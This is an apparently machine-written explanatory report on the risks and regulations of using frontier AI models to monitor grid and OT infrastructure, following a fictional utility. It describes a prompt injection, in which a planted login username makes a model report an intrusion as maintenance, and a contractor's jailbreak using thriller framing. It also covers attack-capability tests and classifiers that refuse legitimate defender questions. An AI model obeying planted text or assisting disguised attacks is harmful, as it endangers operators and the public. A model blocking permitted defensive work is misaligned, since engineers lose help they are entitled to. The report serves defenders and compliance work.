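# Security risks of using frontier AI models to monitor regulated infrastructure

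## What the model does in a monitoring system and what can go wrong

The operators of power grids, water works, telephone networks and large computer networks monitor them day and night for faults and intruders. Some have begun to give part of this work to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models currently available. Such a model can read a list of alarms, explain in plain words what has probably broken and suggest a repair. It can also be wrong, and an outsider can mislead it by planting text in the data it reads. Governments regulate most of these industries, so an operator who wants to use a model has to show regulators, auditors and customers that the arrangement is safe. What counts as safe depends a good deal on the model's job and on whether its work affects an office computer or an electrical transformer.

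### Monitoring without AI

Monitoring starts with telemetry, the data and alarms that systems send to those who monitor them. In a survey of 183 papers on language models in IT operations, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) sort computer telemetry into metrics (numbers such as processor load or network delay), logs (dated text records of events) and traces (the path of one request through all the programs that handle it). A substation also sends voltages, oil temperatures and circuit breaker positions. Software checks all this against rules that engineers wrote in advance. For example, it raises an alarm if the oil in a transformer passes a set temperature or someone makes ten failed login attempts in a minute.

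Someone on shift then acknowledges the alarm, checks nearby readings, finds out whether a crew is working on the site, and opens a ticket, a numbered record that stays open until the problem is dealt with. If the fix requires changing a setting, an engineer writes a change request, a second person approves it, and someone applies the change in an agreed time window, with a way to reverse it if it goes wrong.

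Paperwork for equipment changes is slow, and staff complain about it, but it also helps reveal intruders. In August 2026, five US agencies listed signs of an intruder in industrial equipment, including commands outside the change window and configuration changes with no matching ticket (NSA, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, 2026).

### Why an error in OT is different

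IT monitoring covers systems such as servers, office networks and billing. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that control physical equipment such as substations and pumps. NIST, the US standards institute, defines OT as systems that interact with the physical world, detecting or directly causing changes by monitoring or controlling devices and processes. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) do much of this work. They are small, rugged computers that open a valve or start a pump when the conditions in their program are met.

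A bad change to an IT system usually causes an outage and requires a restore from backup, but a bad change to industrial equipment can destroy it. *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an attack on an Israeli food producer in which an intruder switched two sets of refrigeration valves to manual and held them open. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system, partly because the replacement compressors did not match the old ones. The same valve settings would have destroyed the compressors if a well-meaning engineer had entered them on bad advice. Because of this kind of risk, NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) treats performance, reliability and safety as needs specific to OT.

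In practice, IT and OT are hard to separate. Supervisory software for a whole plant often runs on an ordinary Windows machine, and investigators then wrongly classify attacks on it as "IT-only", according to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, which cites figures from the OT security company Dragos. Fewer than 10 percent of OT networks worldwide have network monitoring. Of the incidents Dragos handled in 2025, 30 percent began with someone's suspicion that something was wrong, and in most of those cases nobody had recorded the telemetry that could have confirmed an attack. Dragos sells such monitoring, so it has an interest in reporting this gap. Even so, AI cannot fill the gap, because a model cannot find faults in data that nobody collected.

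### Three levels of authority

Rules and older machine-learning tools handle numbers well and text badly. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a log line that ends "instruction cache parity error corrected". Older software strips the date and part number from such a line to get a template, then looks for odd sequences of templates. Its performance can fall sharply after even a minor change to the system that writes the logs. The main attraction of large language models is that they can take the text more or less as it stands, together with the manuals, old tickets and shift notes that a person would consult.

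A frontier model can have any of three levels of authority in a monitoring system. At the lowest level, it summarises and classifies. For example, if forty alarms arrive during a storm, it might attribute thirty-eight to one lightning strike and flag the other two for a person to review. At the middle level, it suggests a cause, a further check or a new setting, and a person decides what to do. At the highest level, it acts through software tools that turn its output into commands, such as blocking a network address or changing a setting.

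Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, define each level of a similar ladder by three sets: the tools the model can use to look things up, the tools it can use to change things, and the gates it cannot bypass. An authorisation gate, for instance, is ordinary software outside the model that checks trusted records before a proposed action goes ahead. Under this definition, the level depends on the permissions the operator grants and not on the model's capability, so the same model can be at the lowest level in one company and the highest in another.

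Bilal and colleagues found that the evidence for safety does not grow as models are given more authority. It is comparatively strong for models that read and diagnose, and much less complete for models that change configurations or run without a person in the loop. They also point out that older methods, which trace faults through a map of what depends on what, are cheaper and easier to interpret, so a language model is worth adding only if it improves on them. All of this evidence comes from IT. Bilal and colleagues cover networks and cloud services, and Zhang and colleagues excluded studies of mechanical devices. For a power company, the best-supported use of a model is therefore only to read and diagnose, and even that support comes from data centres.

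Operational technology (OT) brings its own risks. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other US and foreign agencies, accepts that AI can save money and improve decisions. It also warns that a model of a physical process can become less accurate as the plant changes, and that AI can create ways to bypass safety procedures.

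### An electricity company with two subsidiaries

Tarnwick Power, a fictional company used here as an example, has one subsidiary in the United States and one in the European Union, which answer to different regulators and have different legal duties. Each runs high-voltage lines, substations and ordinary corporate IT. At busy times, each control room receives more alarms than its staff can read. Tarnwick wants to use a hosted model, which runs on computers belonging to the developer (the company that trains the model) or to a cloud provider, so some telemetry has to leave the company. At first the model will read alarms, write incident summaries and open tickets. Later, Tarnwick would like it to propose configuration changes too.

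Tarnwick's plan has the model open tickets before it proposes configuration changes, so the plan does not move up the levels quite as gradually as its managers think. Opening a ticket is already an action through a tool, while proposing a change belongs to the middle level because a person still decides. Opening a ticket is a small action and moves no equipment, but security staff use tickets to check whether a change is legitimate, and an authorisation gate may use them too. A model that can write a convincing ticket can, by mistake or under somebody's influence, supply the paperwork for a change that nobody approved.

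It is hard to establish how many companies are doing this, and figures for utilities alone are scarce. RCR Wireless (2026) reported a survey of industrial organisations by Cisco, which sells network equipment. Forty percent called cybersecurity the biggest obstacle to adopting AI, and 85 percent expected AI to improve their cybersecurity. These answers are compatible, since a firm may fear that attackers will get in through a model and still want to use one for defence. SANS (2026), a security training organisation, announced new survey data in October on "AI systems now connected to the control systems themselves". That line, from the notice for a sponsored webcast, suggests that some plants have given AI systems the highest level of authority, but does not indicate how many.

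### What attackers do with AI

Tarnwick's model would read telemetry from networks that people are trying to break into. The five US agencies reported that attackers were using AI to write scripts against Siemens PLCs, with energy and water among the most targeted sectors. The scripts can read and write a controller's memory, and the attackers disguise them as legitimate monitoring tools. The agencies judged that the activity was mostly reconnaissance for later disruption.

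Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, described a wave of attacks on US water systems that summer. In some towns, hackers changed the water pressure and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. The Telegraph also reported that hackers backed by Iran had forced a British power plant to shut down for four days, without affecting the wider supply. Much about the British case remains unknown, including the type of plant. AI's role is clearer in the water system attacks, where an AI-generated script targeted a type of device central to the attacks, though nobody has shown that they would have failed without it.

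AI mainly makes expertise easier to get. Kaspersky's industrial security team counted about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Help Net Security concluded that the few that reached machinery differed only in whether the attacker understood the machinery well enough to break it. Attackers used to get that understanding by buying the device or studying its manuals, a specialist at the security firm Nozomi Networks told Sabin. Two sets of findings from October 2026 suggest how much of that understanding a model can now supply.

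The first comes from the consultancy Booz Allen, which tested AI models in an isolated operational technology (OT) laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. They navigated systems they had not seen before, changed approach when blocked, and moved physical equipment. Starting from a foothold at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. Conditions in a working utility are less controlled than in a laboratory, so the 16-minute figure will not transfer directly. Still, a night shift that took half an hour to respond to an alarm would be too late.

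Frenos, a security company, tested only how well ten models could plan attacks (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*). The models received information about possible targets and had to put together the steps of an attack. The nearly 17,000 tests included 2,520 attempts at a complete plan. Three models succeeded in roughly 90 percent of attempts, while three others that the researchers also placed at the frontier succeeded in only 17.9 to 31.9 percent. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the best foreign one reached 36.2 percent and the best American one 5.2 percent.

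Frenos assessed plans on paper, which were not tried against a real firewall, and it sells protection against the threat it measured. It also withheld the names of the models, so Tarnwick cannot look up its own candidate. The spread in scores is hard to interpret because a low score might mean that a model lacks the skill or that it declined to help, and the difference matters to a defender. The scores are also not an upper limit, since Frenos used a fairly simple set-up around the models. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested seven models on a simulated corporate network and a simulated industrial one. Performance kept rising as the models got more computing time and showed no sign of levelling off, so a patient attacker can get some of the improvement by paying for more computing time.

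Defenders can use the same skill. Anthropic describes how PNNL, a US national laboratory, used Anthropic's Claude to imitate attacks on a model water treatment plant so that staff could study them. PNNL estimated that the work took three hours instead of several weeks. But requests from someone who wanted to poison a town's water would look much the same as those from PNNL's researchers.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

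Developers deal with that ambiguity through safeguards, which are measures to stop a model from giving dangerous help. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, limit who gets access, and have people review suspicious use. Many filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block any that appear dangerous.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its developer's safeguards and obtain forbidden help. Suppose a contractor with access to Tarnwick's chat window has a grudge against a former employer, another utility. He asks how to make the protective equipment in its substations cut the power, and a classifier blocks the request. He then asks for technical detail for a thriller, a little at a time over several messages, and gets usable instructions.

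Prompt injection means placing text in the data a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction or as authoritative. It can work even when the user is honest and asks a harmless question. Suppose an outsider tries to log in to one of Tarnwick's remote-access servers and enters a username saying that this is approved maintenance and that monitoring tools should file it as routine. The login fails, but the server copies the text into its log. The outsider then gets in by another route. In the morning, an engineer asks the model what happened overnight. The model treats the planted text as authoritative and attributes the whole episode to planned maintenance.

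The difference matters when Tarnwick chooses its defences. A classifier that looks for dangerous requests may stop the contractor, but the outsider's sentence contains nothing dangerous for it to detect. Developers do train models to resist planted instructions, but an operator would need to measure how well that works on its own kind of data. A successful injection affects Tarnwick's control room directly, whereas a stranger jailbreaking the same model elsewhere has no effect there that day, though the developer may respond by tightening its safeguards or restricting access.

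### Five ways to fail

To put the model into service, Tarnwick will need an assurance case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument must address five failures.

1. Missed or invented faults: the model overlooks a real fault or attack in the telemetry, or reports one that does not exist.
2. Manipulated judgement: text that an outsider has planted in the data leads the model to a false conclusion.
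3. Unauthorised action: the model uses a tool to do something that nobody entitled to approve it has approved.
4. Leaked data: network plans, passwords or customer records that pass through the model reach people who should not have them.
5. Refusal or loss of service: the model declines a legitimate question or becomes unavailable, and the operator has to rely on a fallback, the model or procedure that takes over.

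Of the five risks, only unauthorised action requires the model to have tools. Tarnwick is exposed to the other four as soon as its staff rely on a summary from the model. The model may well refuse a request at the worst moment, because an engineer responding to an attack on a PLC has to ask the sort of question that a classifier is designed to block.

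## Working out which rules apply and what proof they require

The United States and the European Union both have rules for grid control systems and their data, and the EU also regulates AI that protects people or property from harm. Neither has rules specifically for language models that read grid alarms, so which rules apply to Tarnwick depends on what the model does there. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that US infrastructure is adopting AI faster than it can guard against the risks. Regulation is also behind, since some rules that matter to Tarnwick are still drafts and others take effect only in 2027 or 2028.

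### From function to rule to evidence

Tarnwick calls its plan "the AI monitoring project", a name too vague for legal analysis. The compliance staff therefore break the project into functions and look for the rules that apply to each: reading logs from office IT, reading security logs from the control centre's network, interpreting alarms from lines and substations, opening tickets and, later, proposing configuration changes. The same model, under the same contract, is almost unregulated when it reads the mail server's logs but may be "high-risk" under EU law when it interprets alarms about grid stability.

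They also note how binding each rule is. Binding law carries penalties, and US regulators can fine a grid company more than a million dollars a day for each violation. Official guidance carries no penalty, but an investigator judging whether a company took reasonable care will probably have read it. Contractual standards bind a company only because it has agreed to them in a contract. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, and SOC 2, an auditor's report on a supplier's controls, usually apply this way. The safety commitments that developers publish are voluntary, and Tarnwick could probably not enforce them unless its contract repeats them.

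The last step is to identify, for each rule, a record that somebody at Tarnwick can produce as proof of compliance. A policy that staff must review security logs doesn't prove that they do, so an auditor will want to see last month's review, with the date, the events sampled and the reviewer's name. US auditors publish a list of what they may ask for, called the "Evidence Request Tool". *Tech Talk with RF* (2026), from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that audit grid companies, announced version 9 of the tool.

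### When the model falls under NERC CIP

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) makes them mandatory. The cybersecurity standards have the prefix CIP, for Critical Infrastructure Protection. Under CIP-002, a company sorts its grid control systems into low, medium and high impact, and ReliabilityFirst expects the company to report any change of category. Low-impact sites have far fewer duties. Suppose Tarnwick's US control centre is high impact and its larger substations are medium.

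These categories cover equipment whose loss, degradation or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. Tarnwick's managers are inclined to think the model falls outside them, because the control room would still get every alarm on its old screens if the model went down. That reasoning addresses loss of the model but not its misuse. If operators come to rely on the summaries during a storm, an outsider who can distort a summary might get them to open the wrong breaker well within 15 minutes. The case for leaving the model out of scope therefore depends on how staff use it. Tarnwick should record its reasoning, along with a control-room rule that nobody switches equipment based on a summary alone.

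Using the model for security work can also bring it into scope. Many of the CIP duties for protected systems also apply to systems that control or monitor electronic access to them, known as Electronic Access Control or Monitoring Systems (EACMS). A tool that reads the control centre's login records and raises alerts about intruders fits this category. There is a stronger case for treating a tool as outside it if the tool reads a copy of those records afterwards and another system raises the alerts. An auditor might disagree, so it would be safer for Tarnwick to ask its regional body before building anything.

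### The CIP duties that touch monitoring

CIP-007 requires the company to log successful and failed logins and detected malicious code, and to raise an alert for malicious code and for any failure of the logging itself. At a control centre like Tarnwick's, it must keep the logs for 90 days. For high-impact systems, someone must also review a summary or sample of the logged events at least every 15 days to find incidents that the alerts missed. A language model could help with that review, but its summaries would not count as logs, so Tarnwick would still have to keep the originals. If the required alerts came only from the model, any outage at the developer could be a violation.

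If an intruder already has a valid password, monitoring under CIP-007 may detect nothing beyond the login. CIP-015, which FERC approved in 2025, therefore requires monitoring of traffic inside the protected network. The company must collect feeds of network activity, detect anomalies, and evaluate each one to decide what to do. It must also retain the data on anomalies and protect it from deletion or tampering. Control centres have until 1 October 2028 to comply, and the other medium-impact sites with outside network connections have until 2030. The standard leaves the choice of method to the company, so a frontier model could help with the evaluation. Tarnwick would need a record of each anomaly, the model's assessment of it and a named analyst's decision.

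CIP-010 governs change control. The company must keep a baseline for each system, listing such things as software versions, open network ports and security patches. Someone must authorise each change to the baseline, and staff must check afterwards that it has not weakened the security controls. For high-impact systems, they must also test the change first. A model may propose changes under these rules, because a proposal does not alter the system. But if the model can open tickets, a ticket does not prove that a person authorised the change. Tarnwick therefore needs a separate authorisation field that a person fills in under their own login and that the model has no permission to write to.

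If the model itself is in scope, CIP-010 would also require Tarnwick to include the model's version in the baseline and to authorise and test every update. This would be difficult with a hosted model because the developer may update it on its own schedule.

Even a model that is out of scope may receive protected data. CIP protects information that someone could use to break into a grid control system, such as a collection of network addresses or a network diagram. This is usually called BCSI, for BES (bulk electric system) Cyber System Information. Alarm text rarely counts by itself, but firewall logs and configuration files may well count. *Grid Transformation*, an article by Mejia from the Texas regional body, names the two requirements that apply when this information goes to the cloud. CIP-011 R1 requires a method for identifying and protecting the information, including in transit and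 in use. CIP-004 R6 requires the company to authorise each person's access according to need, recheck it at least every 15 months and remove it by the end of the next day when someone leaves. So Tarnwick must know which of the developer's employees, if any, can open its data.

CIP-013 requires the company to have a plan for buying equipment and services securely for its high- and medium-impact systems and their EACMS. The plan has to cover how suppliers will report incidents and known vulnerabilities, how the company checks that software is genuine, and how the parties control remote access. The standard does not hold the company responsible for whether the supplier keeps its promises, and auditors do not judge the terms of the contract, so a company can comply fully and still have a poor supplier.

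Incidents fall under CIP-008. The company must report an incident within one hour of determining that it is reportable, and an attempt to compromise a protected system by the end of the next day. These reports go to E-ISAC, the industry's information-sharing centre, and to CISA, according to ReliabilityFirst.

### The unsettled position on cloud services

Tarnwick wants a hosted model, but the CIP standards date from a time when companies owned their computers. An earlier version of CIP-004 regulated access to "physical storage locations" for protected information, which effectively banned storing that information in the cloud. According to Energy Central, a website for the power industry, the worse effect was that the wording also kept utilities from using cloud software, much of which needs the information to work. NERC (2024) confirms that the revised CIP-004 and CIP-011 allow cloud storage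 of protected information.

Running the control systems themselves in the cloud is harder. No CIP requirement expressly forbids it for medium- and high-impact systems, but utilities act as if one did, according to Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud*. Their caution is understandable because CIP duties apply to identifiable devices, and a cloud customer cannot identify the server that did the work or show an auditor its baseline.

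NERC's Project 2023-09 would allow but not require cloud services for systems under CIP, and has produced drafts of a new CIP-100 series. In *NERC's Proposed CIP-100 Series* (2026), HSI, a training and compliance company, expects the main document to be a plan that shows how the utility implements each security control and which controls fall to the cloud provider. HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026) reports that informal comments on four of the drafts closed on 21 August 2026, with formal comments and ballots expected later in the year. As of August, NERC had not adopted any of the series, and the drafts created no duties.

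On 1 December 2026 the US Department of Energy published a 244-page cybersecurity profile for cloud services in OT. Tarnwick's engineers will find it useful, particularly its 56 lists of controls that a cloud provider should have, which they can give to bidders. It will be less useful to Tarnwick's compliance staff because it is not meant for regulatory use, according to its disclaimer, and its body text mentions the CIP standards only once. Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* (2026) concludes that the compliance questions about cloud are unchanged.

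This suggests a modest first design for the US subsidiary. Tarnwick's own equipment would do the logging and alerting that CIP requires, and the hosted model would read copies of selected data under the rules for protected information. Nothing an auditor checks would then depend on whether the model is running or which version is in use, but Tarnwick would have to keep paying for the older tools.

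### High-risk monitoring under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the AI itself. It is binding in every member state, and its heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems. These include safety components used in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, so older summaries may be out of date. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text with the changes marked.

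Under the amended definition, a component is a safety component if its purpose is to protect people or property by preventing or reducing a risk, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger them, whatever its purpose. A new paragraph excludes systems used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency, automation and similar functions, but the next paragraph brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that systems that seem unrelated to safety can qualify because of the consequences of a malfunction. Tarnwick therefore cannot settle whether the model is a safety component by calling it an assistant.

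The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) help clarify which systems count as high-risk, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They date from May, before the new definition became law. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the draft narrows the category considerably by requiring that the organisation using the system be a "critical entity" designated under a separate EU directive on resilience. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify these entities. Suppose Tarnwick's EU subsidiary is one.

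Two of the draft's examples come close to what Tarnwick plans. An AI system that detects anomalies in grid data to monitor load distribution, grid stability or shutdown procedures is high-risk, while one for cybersecurity monitoring of energy networks is not. Tarnwick wants one model to do both jobs. Recital 55 of the Act, as reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX, exempts components intended "solely" for cybersecurity, and a combined system would lose that exemption. Tarnwick would do best to set up two systems on the same underlying model, each with its own stated purpose, data and permissions, so that the duties for grid alarms do not apply to the security logs.

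Even a pure security tool may not be exempt. The cybersecurity exemption appears in a recital and in draft guidelines but not in the definition itself, and the definition's second alternative depends on what happens when the component fails. A court would read the definition in light of the recital, so the exemption will probably hold, but Tarnwick should keep a written argument that does not rely on it alone.

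McCann FitzGerald report that the draft treats a predictive maintenance tool for gas pipelines as outside the high-risk category where the existing safety systems continue to operate independently. Tarnwick's best available argument is that the same reasoning covers its alarm summaries. It could argue this if its ordinary alarm list and its protective relays, which cut the power when they detect a fault, work whether or not the model does. It would have to prove this with a test in which staff switch the model off and feed it wrong answers. The argument will weaken the longer operators read the summaries and neglect the alarm list.

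The Act also lets a provider claim an exception for a listed system that performs only a narrow or preparatory task. McCann FitzGerald expect this exception to be of little use here, because a system that directly protects infrastructure does more than a preparatory task.

### Who counts as the provider, and from when

The Act puts most of its duties on the provider, who develops a system or puts it into service under its own name, and fewer on the deployer, who uses it. An operator can be the provider even if another company trained the model. Under Article 25, a firm that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes over as provider. Tarnwick would also become the provider if it built its own monitoring system on the developer's model and put it into service for its own use. In either case, Tarnwick would be responsible for the risk management,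 technical documentation and conformity assessment, though it may carry out the assessment itself for this category of system.

The original provider must then cooperate, which under the 2026 wording means handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. These duties do not apply if the provider has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, and a single line in the terms of service might be enough. A separate paragraph, which has no such exception, requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to agree in writing on the information and access needed for compliance. It is unclear how the two provisions interact. Tarnwick should read the developer's terms before designing anything, and treat a ban on high-risk use as a reason to choose another supplier.

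The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already in service on the relevant date stays outside the Act until its design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If Tarnwick launched its system in November 2027, later changes could still bring it under the Act. Going from summarising alarms to proposing configuration changes is surely a significant design change, and replacing the underlying model may be one too. Companies must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whether or not a system is high-risk.

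The high-risk duties, once they apply, require a few things that Tarnwick can build in from the start. The system must record events automatically, and the logs must be kept for at least six months. That is longer than the 90 days under CIP-007, so one retention period of six months or more would serve both subsidiaries. People must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and the deployer must assign this work to staff with the competence and authority to do it. An arrangement in which a night-shift engineer must call a manager before overruling the model would not satisfy this requirement. The system must also reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and resist outsiders' attempts to alter its output by exploiting its weaknesses, including through prompt injection.

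### NIS2 and the reporting deadlines

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, applies to Tarnwick's electricity business whether or not it uses AI. It takes effect through national laws, so the compliance staff must check the law in the subsidiary's country. The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act did not change NIS2. The directive requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures that take account of the state of the art and of cost, including incident handling, business continuity, access control and supply chain security. The directors must approve and oversee these measures, and can be liable for failures. A security tool that falls outside the AI Act's high-risk category therefore still needs a risk assessment under NIS2, as does its developer, as a supplier.

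NIS2 requires a covered organisation to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. An incident is significant, roughly, if it causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. Once its high-risk duties apply, the AI Act also requires a report within two days if a high-risk system has caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

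The one-hour deadline under CIP-008 starts when the company determines that an incident is reportable, whereas the 24-hour deadline under NIS2 starts when the company becomes aware of the incident. Suppose the model labels an intrusion as planned maintenance, as in the earlier example of a planted username, and an engineer notices the mistake two days later. Tarnwick can argue that it became aware only then, but its regulator may answer that the evidence was in the logs all along and that Tarnwick chose the tool that missed it. Tarnwick's position would be stronger if a person had reviewed a sample of the events the model dismissed.

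### What the official guidance adds

The December 2025 joint guidance on AI in operational technology (OT), led by CISA and the Australian cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), is voluntary and, according to its disclaimer, imposes no requirements. It has four principles and is still the most specific official text on Tarnwick's situation.

The first is to understand AI. Operators should know the risks, agree with their suppliers on who is responsible for what, and train staff to check a model's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor. They should also keep up the manual skills that people lose when a machine does the work.

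Under the second principle, an operator considers whether OT needs the AI at all. The agencies want operators to compare it with established tools before buying, and to protect engineering data such as network diagrams, which stay useful to an attacker for years. Buyers should insist on knowing where a supplier hosts its models, controlling how their data is used and being able to switch AI features off. Data should flow out of the OT network, so that the AI has no standing connection back into it.

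The third principle is governance and assurance. Senior managers take responsibility, and staff test the system away from live equipment before using it in production. The operator sets performance thresholds below which it returns to non-AI systems. The agencies concede that current AI standards are mostly for IT and that AI decisions can be hard to explain to an auditor.

The fourth is oversight and failsafe practices. Operators should list every AI component, log its inputs and outputs under its own identity, and pass its recommendations through the existing change process. They should also include the AI in their incident response plans and plan how to bypass or replace it when it fails.

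The agencies are more direct than any of the laws about large language models in OT. They write that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they may be unreliable and can invent information. The agencies place language models mainly in business networks, working on data exported from OT. Tarnwick's plan to summarise alarms is consistent with this advice. If Tarnwick later lets the model act on grid equipment, it will need a good explanation for departing from the advice.

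The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Frontier artificial intelligence* is mainly about attackers who use frontier models, but it also includes advice for defenders. The centre advises organisations to assume that AI-driven attacks may get past preventive controls and move faster than suppliers can issue fixes. It advises infrastructure companies to prepare to operate for extended periods cut off from the internet. The centre also encourages defenders to use AI themselves and to apply "zero trust" to AI agents, which means checking an agent's permission each time it requests a new resource.

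Some of this advice conflicts. Tarnwick would lose a hosted model as soon as it disconnected from the internet, so its isolation plan has to work without one. The centre also recommends patching more often and with shorter testing, while CIP-010 requires tests before changes to high-impact systems. The US subsidiary has to follow CIP-010, which is binding, but it can save time by keeping a test environment permanently ready.

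NIST is preparing a profile that would apply its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to critical infrastructure. The concept note of 7 April, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), lists plant monitoring systems among its examples. These should be hardened against hostile input, and staff should watch for conditions outside the range in which the system has been verified. The note also covers predictable behaviour, explainability and safe failure, all of which are difficult for a language model. In June 2026, NIST's *Concept Note* page still offered only this note and an invitation to join a community of interest. Tarnwick can use the general framework now, but it cannot yet claim to follow the profile.

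### Whether any rule requires safeguards that cannot be bypassed

None of these rules requires perfect security. NIS2 requires proportionate measures, and the AI Act requires an appropriate level of robustness. The CIP standards are stricter in form, since a missing log can be a violation even if no harm followed, but they prescribe tasks without guaranteeing that those tasks will keep every attacker out. The joint guidance states that risk cannot be reduced to zero and that incidents are inevitable.

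The clearest evidence of how EU lawmakers think about jailbreaks comes from an unrelated part of the AI Act. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. If a system is not intended to generate such material but does so in a foreseeable and reproducible way, its provider needs "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report. The European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material from being generated or sufficiently reduce the likelihood of it. The test takes account of foreseeable ways around the safeguards. If lawmakers did not demand an unbreakable filter even for this material, it would be odd to read such a demand into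 the looser wording on infrastructure.

A reported jailbreak of Tarnwick's model would therefore not put the company in breach by itself. Ignoring the report might, because judging whether a security measure is proportionate requires considering the known ways to bypass it. A contract can also require more than the law does. If a customer proposes a clause requiring Tarnwick to guarantee that nobody can bypass the model's safeguards, Tarnwick should refuse to sign, since neither it nor the developer could keep that promise.

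### Duties, evidence and owners at Tarnwick

| Duty and its force | Evidence to hold | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Classify each function (law: CIP-002, AI Act) | Signed scope decision for each function, with reasons and a review date | Compliance manager |
| Log and review security events (US law: CIP-007) | Original logs, alert records and dated 15-day reviews with the reviewer's name | Head of security |
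| Monitor internal network traffic (US law: CIP-015, from October 2028) | Record of each anomaly, the model's reading of it and the analyst's decision | Head of security |
| Control changes (US law: CIP-010) | Baseline, test result and a person's authorisation in a field the model cannot write | OT engineering manager |
| Protect grid system information (US law: CIP-004, CIP-011) | List of data the model may receive, access list and removal dates | Information protection officer |
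| Manage suppliers (law: CIP-013 for systems in scope, NIS2) | Purchasing plan, risk assessment of the developer and terms on notifying incidents | Head of procurement |
| Settle the provider's role (EU law: AI Act, from December 2027) | Statement of intended purpose, developer's terms on high-risk use and written agreement on access | EU general counsel |
| Keep logs, human oversight and robustness for high-risk functions (EU law: AI Act, from December 2027) | Six months of logs, named overseers, override drills and results of tests with hostile input | EU control-room manager |
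| Support staff's understanding of AI (EU law: AI Act, now) | Training material and attendance records | Head of training |
| Report incidents (law: CIP-008, NIS2, AI Act) | Table of deadlines, contact list, drill records and times of awareness and determination | Incident response manager |
| Keep safety independent of the model (joint guidance; supports the AI Act classification) | Results of a test with the model switched off and another with false output | OT engineering manager |
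| Operate in isolation (Canadian guidance) | Exercise report from a shift without internet access or the hosted model | US and EU control-room managers |
| Meet customers' standards (contract) | Register of clauses, with the certificate or report that answers each | Contracts manager |

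## Checking the supplier's safety evidence and data handling

Under both CIP-013 and NIS2, Tarnwick is expected to look into its suppliers, and it can do much of that work before running its own tests. Suppose its shortlist has one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Both developers publish test results, and outsiders have examined both companies. For each document, Tarnwick's security staff need to know who chose the tests, who could remove results before publication, and whether anyone tested the version on sale.

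### The developer's system card

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model, describing how it tested the model and what it found. The developer chooses the tests and decides what to publish, so the card is closer to a manufacturer's data sheet than to an inspector's report. It is still usually the most detailed evidence a buyer can get. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through Anthropic's November 2026 card chapter by chapter. Tarnwick's staff should start with the chapters on cybersecurity, safeguards and agents. The agents chapter also covers prompt injection.

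Operators should first check which product the supplier's safety results describe. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. For the previous version, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the standard safety results for Mythos 5.1, although most customers could buy only Fable 5.1.

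Results for one product can mislead a buyer of the other, most likely on refusals. Anthropic warned that Fable 5.1's classifiers would keep blocking some harmless requests, because it had chosen a wide safety margin while it improved them. An engineer at Tarnwick who asks about an attack on a PLC could therefore get an answer from Mythos and a refusal from Fable. Test results can also make a product look less safe than it is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for another model, Claude Opus 5.5, reports tests of its behaviour as an agent without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested, but the product on sale may refuse more of them.

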